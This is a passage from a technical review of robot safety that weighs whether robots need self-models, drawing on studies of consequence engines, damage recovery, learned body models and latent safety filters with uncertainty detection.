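The theorems allow for safe machines with no self-model. A wheeled robot with a distance sensor on each side can avoid obstacles if each sensor speeds up the wheel on its own side when an object is near. The robot then turns away from a wall without predicting anything. Some safe behaviour therefore needs no self-model, but this design does not guarantee safety, because the robot may skid or get stuck in a corner.

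Majumdar and colleagues' simulated robot had no model of its body on board, but it did have a guarantee in the form of a statistical bound on its collision rate. The bound was too loose for a hospital ward, but it is as sound as it would be for a robot with a self-model. The engineers did rely on a model of the robot's body in the simulator where they trained it, but the 3/n rule works just as well for a machine that nobody has ever modelled.

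Other robots are too light and slow to do much damage. The energy of an impact is at most mv²/2, where m is the robot's mass and v its speed relative to a person standing still. A 60-kilogram robot at 1.2 metres per second has 43 joules of kinetic energy, and a 1-kilogram robot at 0.3 metres per second has 0.045 joules, about a thousandth as much. The small robot needs no foresight to keep its impacts gentle, provided the building is suitable, because a fall of one metre down a stairwell would give it nearly 10 joules. A patient could still trip over it.

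Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, provide a counterexample from damage recovery, where a self-model seems especially useful. They damaged a six-legged robot in several ways, for instance by removing a leg, and had it find a new way to walk:

1. Before the damage, they used a simulator of the intact robot to build a repertoire of about 13,000 gaits, each with a predicted speed.
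2. After the damage, the robot tried a promising gait and measured how fast it went.
3. It revised its predictions for similar gaits and tried another, until it found one that was close to the best it could still expect.

The robot usually recovered in under two minutes and never identified which leg was broken. By contrast, Bongard and colleagues' robot used an explicit model of its own body to recover.

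How far this counts against Winfield depends on how "self-model" is defined. The table of predicted speeds, which a simulator produced, represents the robot's own abilities, so it is a self-model under a lenient definition. The experiment does show that a damaged robot can recover without diagnosing itself or simulating its body during recovery. It is weaker evidence about safety, because Cully and colleagues measured how well the robot walked. The damaged robot had to try each gait physically, so on a ward it might have fallen on someone before it found one that worked.

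### The version that survives

A self-model is not necessary for safety if the term means an onboard simulator of the robot, because the verified braking rule and the statistical bounds both provide guarantees without one. It is necessary if the term means anything an observer can interpret as a belief, but that definition is so broad that it includes objects as simple as a doorstop. A self-model could also mean something between the two, such as the braking limit stored in a safety layer, but a robot doesn't need that either if engineers give it a fixed distance instead.

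The case for a self-model is stronger when a robot's braking varies a lot. Any proof that a moving robot will stop in time needs an upper limit on its stopping distance, so either the engineers or the robot must know how its body behaves. The engineers' knowledge is enough if the brakes, load and floor vary little. If they vary a lot, a robot that cannot measure its own braking must always leave the stopping distance it would need on a wet floor, whereas one with an up-to-date self-model could leave that distance only where the floor was wet.

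In some places, a robot that always allowed for the worst case might hardly be able to move. A self-model could then be necessary for a robot to be both safe and useful. Nobody has proved this, and a slower robot or a better floor may solve the same problem. The benefit also depends on accurate measurement, because a robot that overestimates its brakes will drive closer to people than one that always assumes the worst.

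## What experiments with self-modelling robots have shown

Experiments can test whether a self-model makes a robot safer, even if the robot can be safe without one. Most experiments on self-modelling robots measure other things, such as how well a damaged robot walks or how accurately an arm predicts its own shape. Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, came closer to measuring safety by sending a robot down a crowded corridor with and without a consequence engine.

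### Six robots in a corridor

The robots were e-pucks, as in the 2014 rescue experiment. One had to travel 2 metres along a corridor 1 metre wide while five others drove around in it, steering away from the walls and each other. The five represented people walking while looking at their phones.

About twice a second, the engine simulated the robot driving to various points in the corridor and predicted where the other robots would go in the meantime. If another robot would come within 22 centimetres at any moment, the engine penalised that destination so heavily that the robot would choose any safe one instead. With the engine off, the robot drove straight for the far end and swerved only when its infrared sensors detected something a few centimetres away.

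Blum and colleagues ran 54 pairs of trials on physical robots and 88 in simulation. Both trials in a pair began from the same positions. They randomly chose which of the six physical robots had the main role, so that one unusually good or bad robot could not bias the result.

| | Physical, engine off | Physical, engine on | Simulated, engine off | Simulated, engine on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time with another robot within 22 cm | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.35% |
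| Time to cross | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |
| Distance driven | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |

The reduction on physical robots is very unlikely to be due to chance, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19 to 28 percentage points. The percentages slightly overstate the engine's benefit, because the robot took 61% longer to cross with the engine on. The time in danger fell from about 5 seconds per crossing to about 0.6 seconds, a nearly eightfold improvement, compared with a twelvefold improvement in the percentage of time in danger.

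In Robohub's *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots* (2018), Winfield reports that the danger fell to "a mean value of zero". That is roughly true of the simulated runs, but the physical robot's share of time in danger was nearly six times as high as the simulated robot's. The engine predicted the simulated runs with the same simulator that produced them, so there was no reality gap. The simulated figure also excludes the 10% to 20% of runs that Blum and colleagues discarded because robots got stuck on walls or occasionally on each other. Weak responses from the robots' virtual sensors probably caused this.

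### How much the self-model contributed

The experiment measured close approaches by other robots rather than injuries. The robot's infrared sensors prevented collisions even with the engine off. A hospital manager would care about near misses too, but a robot that lets people come within 22 centimetres and never touches them may be quite safe.

The comparison was also unequal. Blum and colleagues set the safety distance well beyond the range of the infrared sensors, so the robot without the engine could not tell that anyone had come too close. The robot with the engine received everyone's position from a motion-capture system. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better sensing. They could have tested this by giving the robot without the engine the same positions and a simple rule, such as turning away from anyone within 40 centimetres.

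The 22-centimetre safety distance probably also helped the engine. Increasing the distance steadily raised the danger for the robot without the engine, because more robots counted as too close. The robot with the engine could avoid danger as long as a circle of that radius could fit between the other robots. Preliminary tests had shown that 20 centimetres was just below the distance at which this became impossible, so the experiment used roughly the distance at which the two robots would differ most in danger.

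Finally, switching off the engine removes its models of both the robot and its neighbours, but Winfield's conjecture is about the robot's model of itself. A direct test would keep the predictions about the neighbours and replace the self-model with something crude, such as a dot that moves in a straight line at constant speed. This might make little difference to an e-puck, which travels at about 10 centimetres per second and would stop within 6 millimetres if it braked as hard as the hospital robot in the first example. A detailed self-model should matter much more for a heavy robot that takes a metre to stop.

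### A corridor with few unknowns

The experiment doesn't test an unknown environment in any of the three senses used here:

- The corridor was mapped. The simulator contained a copy of the arena, and the motion-capture system reported where all the robots were 15 times a second.
- The other robots started in random positions, but the engine knew how they would behave because its simulated robots ran exactly the same control code.
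- Conditions matched what the designers assumed, because they had calibrated the simulated sensors and motors against the real ones in advance.

Blum and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified the sensing and supplied the models in advance, and they call the experiment a proof of concept. They defend their use of simple stand-ins for people by citing research in which simple rules reproduced the movements of pedestrians on a pavement and crowds fleeing in panic. Movement on a hospital ward is harder to reproduce with simple rules, because a porter may stop to answer a question or turn back for something she forgot.

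Even in this arena, the engine's measurements were inaccurate, because a calibration plate laid by hand was slightly crooked and rotated the motion-capture system's coordinates by about 3 degrees. Over a metre, that puts a prediction off by about 5 centimetres, nearly a quarter of the safety distance. Blum and colleagues thought this caused far more error than the simulator's inaccuracies did. The engine still worked, partly because it renewed its predictions every half-second, as it did in the rescue experiment.

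### Why looking further ahead can be worse

The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so half a second of computing gave the engine 300 seconds of simulated time, enough for about 30 simulations of 10 seconds each. An e-puck covers about a metre in 10 seconds, which gives it enough time to get out of the way.

A grid of 30 destinations would have used up the budget, so the engine ignored destinations and robots outside an area around it. This reduced the average to about nine simulations per cycle on the physical robots. The engine also adjusted how far ahead it simulated, between 7.5 and 15 seconds. After a safe result, it simulated 50% further ahead the next time. After a dangerous one, it shortened the simulation by 20% and tested the action again at once. If it repeatedly shortened the simulation to the minimum, it would no longer count a danger more than 7.5 seconds away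 against the action.

A robot may need to ignore some predicted dangers, because if it looks too far ahead, it will find that every action is dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that each simulated second carries a 5% chance that somebody comes too close. An action then has a 60% chance of looking safe for 10 seconds, but only a 0.2% chance of looking safe for two minutes. If the robot could choose from 30 independent actions, it would find one that looked safe for two minutes only about 6% of the time, and would be paralysed the rest of the time.

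Part of the trouble is that the engine simulates each action as if the robot could not switch to another, although the real robot can choose a new action every half-second. To simulate those choices, the engine would have to consider 30 options at each of 20 moments in a 10-second plan, which is more than 10²⁹ sequences. Blum and colleagues did not solve this problem. The small proven safety layer avoids it because its prediction ends when the robot has stopped.

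They also cite earlier experiments by Johansson and Balkenius, who found that on simple tasks a purely reactive robot can do better than one that anticipates. The benefit of anticipation depended on how good the predictions were and how far ahead the robot looked, and an intermediate amount of anticipation worked best.

### Recovering from damage

Engineers supplied the corridor robot's self-model. In other research, the robot learns its self-model, often so that it can recover when its body changes.

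The four-legged robot that Bongard and colleagues presented in 2006 started without information about how its parts fitted together. It made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and built 15 candidate models of itself that might explain the readings. It then searched for the movement for which the 15 models' predictions differed most, performed it, and revised the models. After 16 rounds, it used the best model to work out how to walk. When the experimenters removed the lower part of a leg, the robot repeated the process, inferred that the leg was shorter, and found a new gait.

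The robot worked out its own structure more often when it chose informative movements than when it moved at random, in 30 experiments with each method. Disagreement among the models only weakly indicated how wrong they were, with a rank correlation of 0.43 (1 would be perfect). The robot's predictions of how far it would walk were also imprecise, probably in part because friction is hard to predict.

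Bongard told Scientific American that needing few trials matters because a damaged planetary rover that made hundreds of thousands of experimental movements "may damage itself further or fall off a cliff". This is a valid argument about the robot's own safety. Near people, any physical trial is risky, and this method picks the movements whose outcomes the robot is least able to predict.

Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) made the process much faster for a soft robotic wrist in *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*. Six flexible plastic tubes, each with a lattice of struts, move the wrist. A camera inside the wrist records how it deforms, and a learned model estimates the forces acting on it. If a strut breaks, the same deformation corresponds to a different force, so the model's estimates become wrong.

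Their method prepares 30 versions of the model in advance, each representing a different state of damage. After new damage, it collects new measurements and finds the weighted combination of the 30 that fits them best. This took 37 seconds for a single tube, including 30 seconds of data collection. When the team cut tubes at every vertical position in the lattice, adaptation reduced the force-sensing error by 87% on average.

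For the complete wrist, adapting the model reduced the error by 49% compared with using a model fitted to a different state of damage. The remaining errors averaged 1.5 newtons of force and 0.074 newton-metres of torque. When the intact wrist used this sense of force to follow a curved surface, it stayed in contact for 85% of the path. After the team burned one tube and cut another, the wrist failed before it reached the end. Once it had adapted, it again stayed in contact for 85% of the path, averaged over three attempts.

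Before the method could adapt in the seconds given in the paper's title, the team had to record just over six hours of data from intact and damaged tubes. The method also needs trustworthy force measurements to adapt to. These came from a laboratory sensor in the tests, although a known weight would also work. While 37 seconds is short for a repair, it is very long for a safety function. The hospital robot would travel 44 metres in that time with a faulty model, so it would have to notice the damage and stop before adapting.

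### How accurately robots learn their own shape

To avoid collisions, a robot needs a way to predict where its whole arm will be, including the elbow. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) used five depth cameras to record a robot arm moving at random, and trained a neural network on the recordings. Given the arm's joint angles and a point in space, the network predicts how far that point is from the arm's surface. The network takes up only 1.1 megabytes.

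In physical experiments, the model was accurate to about 1% of the workspace, or about a centimetre in a workspace a metre across. The arm used it to plan how to touch a ball 4 centimetres wide without hitting an obstacle. To check for a collision, the planner adds up the predicted distances from the arm to sampled points on the obstacle and reports a collision if the total is small. Taken literally, this rule could miss a fingertip touching one corner of a large block, because the distances to the rest of the block would make the total large. Using the smallest distance instead of the sum would fix this.

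*Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023) simplified the equipment. Two robot arms, each with four joints, learned their own shape from ordinary video of themselves moving at random. They could also learn to predict one part separately, such as the tip of the arm, with extra training on images of that part.

Learning a complete body model can still be slow. In *Self-Modeling Robots by Photographing*, Hu, Yu and Tan (2024) trained their model for 600,000 steps on photographs taken from many angles. They had to start with small movements because the network struggled to learn from random poses. They note that a robot's model gets worse over time through wear, joint faults and damage, which is a good reason to keep relearning it. But a model that takes this long to train will be out of date for some time after each change.

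### Telling its own body from someone else's

A robot that learns its shape from images also has to identify which body in them is its own. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, trained a humanoid with 29 joints to do this. Without being told which body was its own or what it looked like, the robot compared its joint angles with the outlines of two bodies in the image and learned which outline changed in step with the angles.

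It picked the right body in 99.69% of real images that also showed a person, and in 99.50% of simulated images that also showed a second, identical robot. Given the same images and joint angles, the general-purpose models GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview picked correctly in 43% and 63% of the scenes with a person, where guessing would give 50%.

At ten images a second, an accuracy of 99.69% still means an average of about one mistake every 30 seconds. A robot that used the method to remove its own body from its map of obstacles might mistakenly remove the person instead. Chen, Gao and colleagues showed a related problem by swapping some of the outlines used for training. When they swapped 10%, the self-model remained recognisable but began to include a faint extra body where the other one stood, and when they swapped half, it was no longer recognisable.

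The researchers then used the self-model to control the robot's arm. The robot had to touch a small lamp, and they counted a trial as a success if the centre of its hand came within 10 centimetres of the lamp. It succeeded in 44 of 50 trials, with an average miss of 5.1 centimetres. In a harder test, the robot had to reach the lamp through a round hole in a board and succeeded in 10 of 14 trials.

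The harder test counted a success when the hand reached the lamp, whether or not the arm touched the board, so its success rate does not measure safety. The hole was 20 centimetres across and the hand 11.5 centimetres wide, which left about 4 centimetres on each side, less than the average miss in the reaching test. Chen, Gao and colleagues add that their model represents shape but no physics. It cannot predict whether the robot will fall over, and the robot needed support to stay upright while it copied a person's whole-body movements. The camera was fixed nearly 2 metres in front of the robot, not mounted on it.

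### A good picture from a bad model

Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, found that comparing a visual self-model's pictures of a robot with real photographs can be a very misleading way to judge the model. They gave two models of a simulated seven-jointed arm the same surface appearance but different joint axes, the lines around which the joints turn. The two differed by only 0.55 decibels on a standard measure of image quality, but one predicted the hand's position with an average error of 2.5 millimetres and the other with an error of 34.2 millimetres. When the background was changed from white to black, the model with the larger position error scored slightly higher on image quality.

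The models' own calculations did not show the difference in accuracy either. When Chen and Tan used each model to calculate joint angles that would bring the hand to a target, both predicted that the hand would end up within about 0.03 millimetres of it. When the simulated arm moved to those angles, it missed by 2.3 millimetres with the better model and 7.6 with the worse one. A robot that checked its plans only against its own model would therefore have expected about the same accuracy from either.

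They solve this by finding the joint axes separately, moving one joint at a time and measuring the hand's position from outside. This produces an ordinary set of equations for the arm's motion, which engineers can inspect much more easily than a neural network. On a real six-jointed arm, the equations predicted the position of a marker on the hand with a median error of 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 millimetres for a calibrated standard model.

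The learned model lost part of its advantage when the arm had to reach for a target. It found a usable solution for 14 of 15 targets, compared with 12 for the standard model. On the 12 targets that both could reach, the learned model had a larger median error, at 6.0 millimetres compared with 4.8. Marker feedback on the hand's actual position during the movement compensated for some of the learned model's inaccuracy, reducing its error from 6.2 to 4.3 millimetres.

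### Cluttered backgrounds and noisy images

Hu, Lin and Lipson's arms learned in front of a white background, which made it easy to pick out the robot by colour. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra tested the same method in less tidy conditions in *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025). They printed a similar arm, photographed it against several backgrounds and measured how well the software separated the arm from the rest of the image. Their score is the area correctly labelled as robot divided by the total area that was robot, was labelled as robot, or both, so a perfect score is 1.

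| Background | Colour-based method | Rezvani and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful leaves | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Two grey pigeons | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Two black pigeons | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Laboratory | 0.25 | 0.67 |

The colour-based method was almost useless against all four backgrounds, including an ordinary laboratory. Rezvani and colleagues replaced it with a network that learned to recognise the robot, which helped a great deal, but a score of 0.67 still means a third of the combined area was wrong. These scores measure only the outlines, and a self-model built from them could be better or worse.

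They tested the self-models by adding blur, random black and white dots, or grainy noise to the images. Each increased the error in the robot's predicted shape three- to fivefold. Filtering the images first reduced the error to between 0.0061 and 0.0064 for the original method and between 0.0054 and 0.0059 for their own version. They describe both as close to the error without noise.

For comparison, the error was 0.010 if the robot looked up the most similar pose it remembered, and 0.028 if it picked a remembered pose at random. If the error without noise was about 0.005, then the unfiltered images raised it to between 0.015 and 0.025, and the robot would have done better looking up an old pose than using its self-model.

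The repair uses a different filter for each kind of noise, whether blur, dots or grain. A camera on a ward might have a smeared lens and poor light at the same time, so the robot would have to work out which filters to apply. The printed arm was also an easy subject, because its moving parts were black and its base was white to give as much contrast as possible.

### What a certified safety function would need

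None of these studies reports a robot with a certified safety function that relies on a learned self-model. The corridor experiment measured a kind of safety, but its self-model was hand-built. The studies of learned self-models measured how well robots adapted or how accurate their models were. Blum and colleagues wanted to replace their simulator with learned models, but wrote in 2018 that these could not yet match its detail and precision.

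Accuracy would help with safety if engineers used it to set a safety margin. For example, if the model never misplaced the arm by more than 2 centimetres, a planner could treat anything within 2 centimetres of the predicted arm as a collision. But this requires an upper limit on the error, and these studies mostly report averages and medians. A median error of 6.4 millimetres means that half the errors were at least that large.

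Such figures are far from a limit on the robot's error, as the reasoning behind the 3/n rule shows. Chen and Tan measured the error of their real arm in 15 positions. Even if those were independent samples of the positions the arm will use later, engineers could be 95% confident only that at least 82% of future errors will be no larger than the largest of the 15. To make the same claim about 99.9% of future errors, they would need about 3,000 measurements. They would have to repeat the measurements if the robot relearned its self-model after a repair.

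## Can a robot detect that its own model is wrong?

A robot's model of itself may be much less accurate in new surroundings than it was when engineers measured its error. The robot could still be safe if it detected that its predictions had become inaccurate and slowed down or stopped in time, so any safety guarantee in an unfamiliar place depends on how reliably it can detect this. Robots can already detect some errors in their models, but none of the methods below guarantees that they will detect the dangerous ones soon enough.

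ModelPlex makes this kind of check for equations that engineers write by hand. The check is harder to make when the robot has learned its model from camera images, because nobody can read the model's assumptions.

### Simulating before acting with a learned model

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a learned counterpart of Winfield's consequence engine, which they call a latent safety filter. It has these parts:

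- The encoder compresses camera images and the robot's readings of its own position into a list of numbers called the latent state, z. In one experiment the list had 544 numbers.
- The transition model predicts the next latent state, z′, from the current one and an action, a.
- The failure classifier, ℓ(z), gives a margin that is positive if the state looks safe and negative if it looks like a failure. It learns this from images labelled safe or unsafe.
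- The safety value, V(z), is the lowest margin the robot will reach from now on if it takes the best available actions.
- The fallback is a learned policy that picks the action leading to the highest safety value.

The latent state represents the robot and its surroundings together, so engineers cannot inspect or switch off the self-model on its own.

The safety value satisfies a recursive equation:

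V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

The maximum is over the robot's possible actions, and the minimum keeps the lowest margin along the way. Suppose the hospital robot's current margin is 0.6. If it keeps going, it will hit a trolley, and the lowest margin ahead is −0.3. If it brakes, the lowest is 0.2. The maximum is then 0.2, and so is V, so the robot can still avoid the trolley. If it were going so fast that even the best action led to a margin of −0.1, V would be −0.1 although nothing had gone wrong yet.

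Nakamura and colleagues train V with a slightly different version, V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }. The discount factor γ, just below 1, makes repeated calculation settle on a single answer. This is the reachability calculation from the section on safety layers, but with learned dynamics instead of known ones.

Before each action, the latent safety filter predicts the next latent state and checks its safety value. If the value is above a small positive threshold, the robot takes the action, and otherwise it switches to the fallback. Unlike Winfield's engine, which ran its simulations while the robot was working, the filter does most of the simulating during training and stores the results in V, so it has to predict only one step ahead during operation.

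The filter is attractive mainly because engineers can give it examples of a harm instead of a formula. Nakamura and colleagues taught a robot arm not to spill sweets from an open bag, using 1,300 recordings, of which 150 showed the arm picking up the bag and spilling the sweets. In a simulated task, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. A block fell in 36% of runs without the filter and 20% with it, over 50 runs.

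They also say that even a perfectly calculated V would assure safety only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. When they trained a simulated car's world model on data without any right turns, the filter became too cautious, because it treated failure as unavoidable in every state that needed a right turn. Gaps in the data can also make a filter treat unsafe states as safe, which is much more dangerous.

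### An imagined escape

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that has to avoid a circle and a rectangle. The training data did not show the car entering the rectangle. When the world model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the predicted car jumped to a safe place outside it.

The recursive equation cannot correct a wrong prediction. V is the worst margin over the predicted states, so if the prediction leaves out the crash, no negative margin enters the calculation and the filter approves an action that would be fatal.

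Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar does not help much, because a model trained on familiar states tends to predict familiar states even from unfamiliar inputs. Seo and colleagues tested this with a car whose training data contained no failures. A filter that checked only whether the predicted state was familiar classified 44% of the unsafe states as safe. Checking the state and the action together reduced this to 12%.

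### Treating disagreement as a hazard

Seo and colleagues' own filter, UNISafe, reduced it to 5%. It uses five or ten small neural networks, each trained separately to predict the next latent state. Training makes their predictions similar where there is plenty of data. Elsewhere, nothing has forced the predictions to match, so they often differ.

The filter measures the disagreement, u, as

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

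where H is a version of entropy and each prediction is a probability distribution. The subtraction removes randomness that all the networks expect. If a porter is equally likely to turn left or right and every network predicts this, the average prediction is no more spread out than the individual ones, and u is zero. If some networks are sure that she will turn left and others are sure that she will turn right, u is large.

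UNISafe then replaces the margin ℓ(z) with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ε is a threshold and κ a positive constant. The margin is therefore negative whenever the disagreement exceeds ε, even if the predicted state looks perfectly safe. Because this margin goes into the same recursive equation, the robot does more than raise an alarm when its predictions become unreliable. It also avoids states from which it could not help entering unfamiliar territory.

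In one simulated test, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the results were:

| | Finished safely | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe without the subtraction | 54% | 18% | 28% |

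The subtraction matters because without it the arm gave up on more than a quarter of its attempts, though it failed slightly less often (last row).

With a different controller, trained to imitate successful demonstrations, the arm failed 44% of the time with no filter, 51% with the original filter and 15% with UNISafe. The increase in failures with the original filter is further evidence against Winfield's claim that adding such an engine cannot make a robot less safe.

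In the hardware test, a robot arm played the block-stacking game Jenga. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell again in 82% of the replays with the original filter and in 8% with UNISafe. Because the test used only sequences that had toppled the tower, it does not measure how often UNISafe would interrupt safe play.

UNISafe helps most when the training data contain few failures. In another version of the car test, the training data consisted of 1,000 careful drives plus a varying number of random ones. With no random drives, the original filter distinguished safe states from unsafe ones with a balanced accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing, while UNISafe reached 84%. With 500 random drives, both reached 97%.

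### What the calibration promises

Seo and colleagues choose UNISafe's threshold, ε, by conformal prediction. They set aside some recordings from the same source as the training data (30 for the Jenga robot), measure the disagreement in each, and set ε above most of it. This guarantees, with probability at least 90%, that disagreement will be below ε in at least 90% of the steps of a new recording from the same source.

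The guarantee limits how often the filter rejects familiar steps (false alarms), but not how often it misses unfamiliar ones. If all the networks were identical, they would never disagree, so every step would pass and the guarantee would hold even though the filter could not detect anything. The limit is also loose, because at the robot's 15 camera images a second, 10% of steps allows three false alarms every two seconds.

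Seo and colleagues say their assurance covers one component and that the whole system may still fail. They also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and meets no unknown disturbances. If even the fallback action would produce too much disagreement, the robot halts and waits for a person. Halting is reasonable for an arm beside a Jenga tower, but a moving robot needs room to stop.

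Engineers cannot simply calibrate the detector on unfamiliar examples as well, because any examples they collect may be quite different from what the robot will meet. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) uses the "probably approximately correct" framework behind the PAC-Bayes bounds to prove that in some settings no algorithm can learn to detect out-of-distribution inputs reliably. It also notes that the conditions for these impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which a detector can learn in some practical settings.

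Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in a later paper, *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They point out that detection works reasonably well in practice, although the theory is highly pessimistic, and they distinguish two kinds of learnability. Uniform learnability requires a single amount of data to be enough for every case, whereas non-uniform learnability lets the amount depend on the case. Several of the negative results become positive when only non-uniform learnability is required.

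That is encouraging for research on detectors but less useful for a guarantee. Engineers have to know before they release the robot that they have collected enough data, and they can't know this if the amount needed depends on unknown facts about the new environment.

### Predictors that agree and are wrong

A more basic weakness of disagreement is that several predictors can make the same mistake. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied how this happens when a world model predicts many steps ahead without new observations. It used four simulated control tasks to test the type of model behind Dreamer, a widely used learning system on which UNISafe is also built.

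In a 50-step prediction from an unfamiliar state, five predictors disagreed strongly at first, but their disagreement soon fell to the level for familiar states, even as the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. The predictions seemed to drift back towards situations common in training, where the predictors agree. The model also overestimated how well the simulated robot would do. When the model received a new observation at every step, the error from unfamiliar starts shrank instead.

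Berger and colleagues describe their evidence for the drift as qualitative, and they tested only one family of image-based models. For comparison, they looked at a model that works directly with the robot's joint positions and speeds. From an unfamiliar start, its predictions became unstable, and its disagreement was high when its error was high. This is mildly encouraging for self-models, because a model of the robot's own body can often use joint readings. But Bongard's four-legged robot also modelled its own body, and disagreement among its candidate models was only a weak guide to their error.

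In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) show that the predictors can all be wrong about the next step. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives by a simulated car, then added a slippery patch where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. A map of the score showed no noticeable difference between the patch and the rest of the floor.

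Suppose the car normally covers 5 centimetres in one step. All the predictors learned this from the same data, so on the patch they all predict 5 centimetres, but the car moves 7.5. The predictors disagree only where the training data allow different answers, and here the data are consistent about the car's speed but out of date.

Another recent filter, ACoFi, failed the same test. It checks whether the safety values at consecutive steps are consistent, and becomes more cautious if they are not. But the values came from the same wrong model and stayed consistent for several steps after the car reached the patch.

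### Comparing predictions with what happened

The car's camera recorded its actual position, so Cao and Bansal compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next image. They use the distance between the two as the prediction error. When the car reached the slippery patch, this error rose sharply, the filter switched to its fallback earlier, and the car avoided the obstacle.

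The filter turns recent errors into a radius, q, using the adaptive conformal method that widens a margin after each miss. It then replaces the safety value of the predicted state, ẑ, with the lowest value nearby:

V̄(ẑ) = min V(z) over all z within min(q, q_max) of ẑ

When the model has been predicting well, q is small and the filter behaves much like the original one. As predictions get worse, q grows, and a proposed action has to look safe across a wider range of possible outcomes. Capping q at q_max keeps the search from reaching latent states that don't correspond to anything physical.

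Cao and Bansal tested this on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When the model had only its natural errors, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others. They then made the model worse by feeding it delayed images or changing its time step. With the degraded model, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the original filter or ACoFi.

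UNISafe had even fewer failures in these harder tests, but it often stalled because it kept classifying the arm's state as unfamiliar, and therefore unsafe, which triggered the fallback. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more attempts unfinished than before, partly because the controller had never learned to resume after an interruption. Leaving an attempt unfinished is better than breaking a vase, but stalling can sometimes cause harm.

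In the hardware tests, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. In each of three conditions, the team replayed 20 missed throws and 20 successful ones with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs.

- In familiar conditions, all four filters rescued a significant number of the throws that would have missed.
- When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the original filter and ACoFi prevented hardly any failures. Cao and Bansal's filter and UNISafe both prevented many.
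- When the camera images arrived ten steps late, the best of the earlier filters rescued half as many throws as Cao and Bansal's.

The last result supports their explanation, since the late images looked ordinary and were unlikely to make the predictors' outputs differ. But with 20 failed throws per condition, "half as many" is a difference of at most ten throws.

### What the theorem bounds

Cao and Bansal prove an upper bound, which holds with a stated probability, on the share of steps where the prediction error exceeds the radius the filter used. The bound is the sum of the adaptive method's target miss rate, an allowance made when choosing the cap, and a start-up term that shrinks as the run gets longer.

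In the tomato experiment, the target was 20% and the allowance was 25%. The start-up term adds about 11% over ten seconds, or 150 steps. Together, these figures mean the theorem allows the error to exceed the radius on up to 56% of the steps, and even this limit holds only with probability 75%. A theorem that allows the filter to underestimate its error more than half the time gives very little assurance about the tomato, and even less about a patient, though the robot may have done much better in practice.

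The theorem also assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the runs used for calibration. The adaptive method doesn't depend on this assumption, but the cap does. An unexpected slippery patch violates the assumption, and the filter's own interventions may too if the calibration runs contained no recoveries. Cao and Bansal set the cap from familiar runs, so it also limits how cautious the filter can become when an error is much larger than any in those runs. They say that the method is reactive and provides no formal safety guarantee.

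### Hazards that leave no error

A robot can compare its predictions with its observations only using the information its encoder keeps. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes two ways this goes wrong. In an estimation gap, the robot cannot tell that a failure is already happening, for example because an ordinary camera does not show that a pan is overheating. In a prediction gap, the failure is obvious once it happens, but the robot could not have foreseen it, as when it tips a bottle that it cannot see is full.

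An encoder can also discard something that is clearly visible in the camera image. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a ball rolling through a U-shaped maze with a block in a random place. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other.

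The block was visible in the images, but the world model's encoder gave the two scenes in each pair almost exactly the same latent state. A filter using that state made the same decision for both scenes in all 600 pairs, refusing both pushes in 484 and accepting both in 116. Checking for prediction errors would not have revealed the block in advance, because the latent state did not represent the block. Training encouraged the encoder to keep information that helped it predict the next latent state, and it could do that well enough without information about the block.

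### The cost of refusing safe actions

If safe and dangerous situations share a latent state, a filter can avoid the danger only by blocking the safe actions too. Mootz and colleagues measure this overlap by sorting recorded actions into cells with similar latent states and similar actions. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a dangerous one.

Suppose one cell contains 30 safe actions and one dangerous action, and another contains 70 safe actions. The overlap is 30%, because 30 of the 100 safe actions share a cell with a dangerous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse the whole first cell to block the dangerous action, so it also refuses the 30 safe ones. Mootz and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions such a filter can refuse while blocking every recorded dangerous action.

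They then trained more precise filters, which can make different decisions within a cell, and calibrated each to accept about 2% of dangerous actions. The filters differed in which latent state they used:

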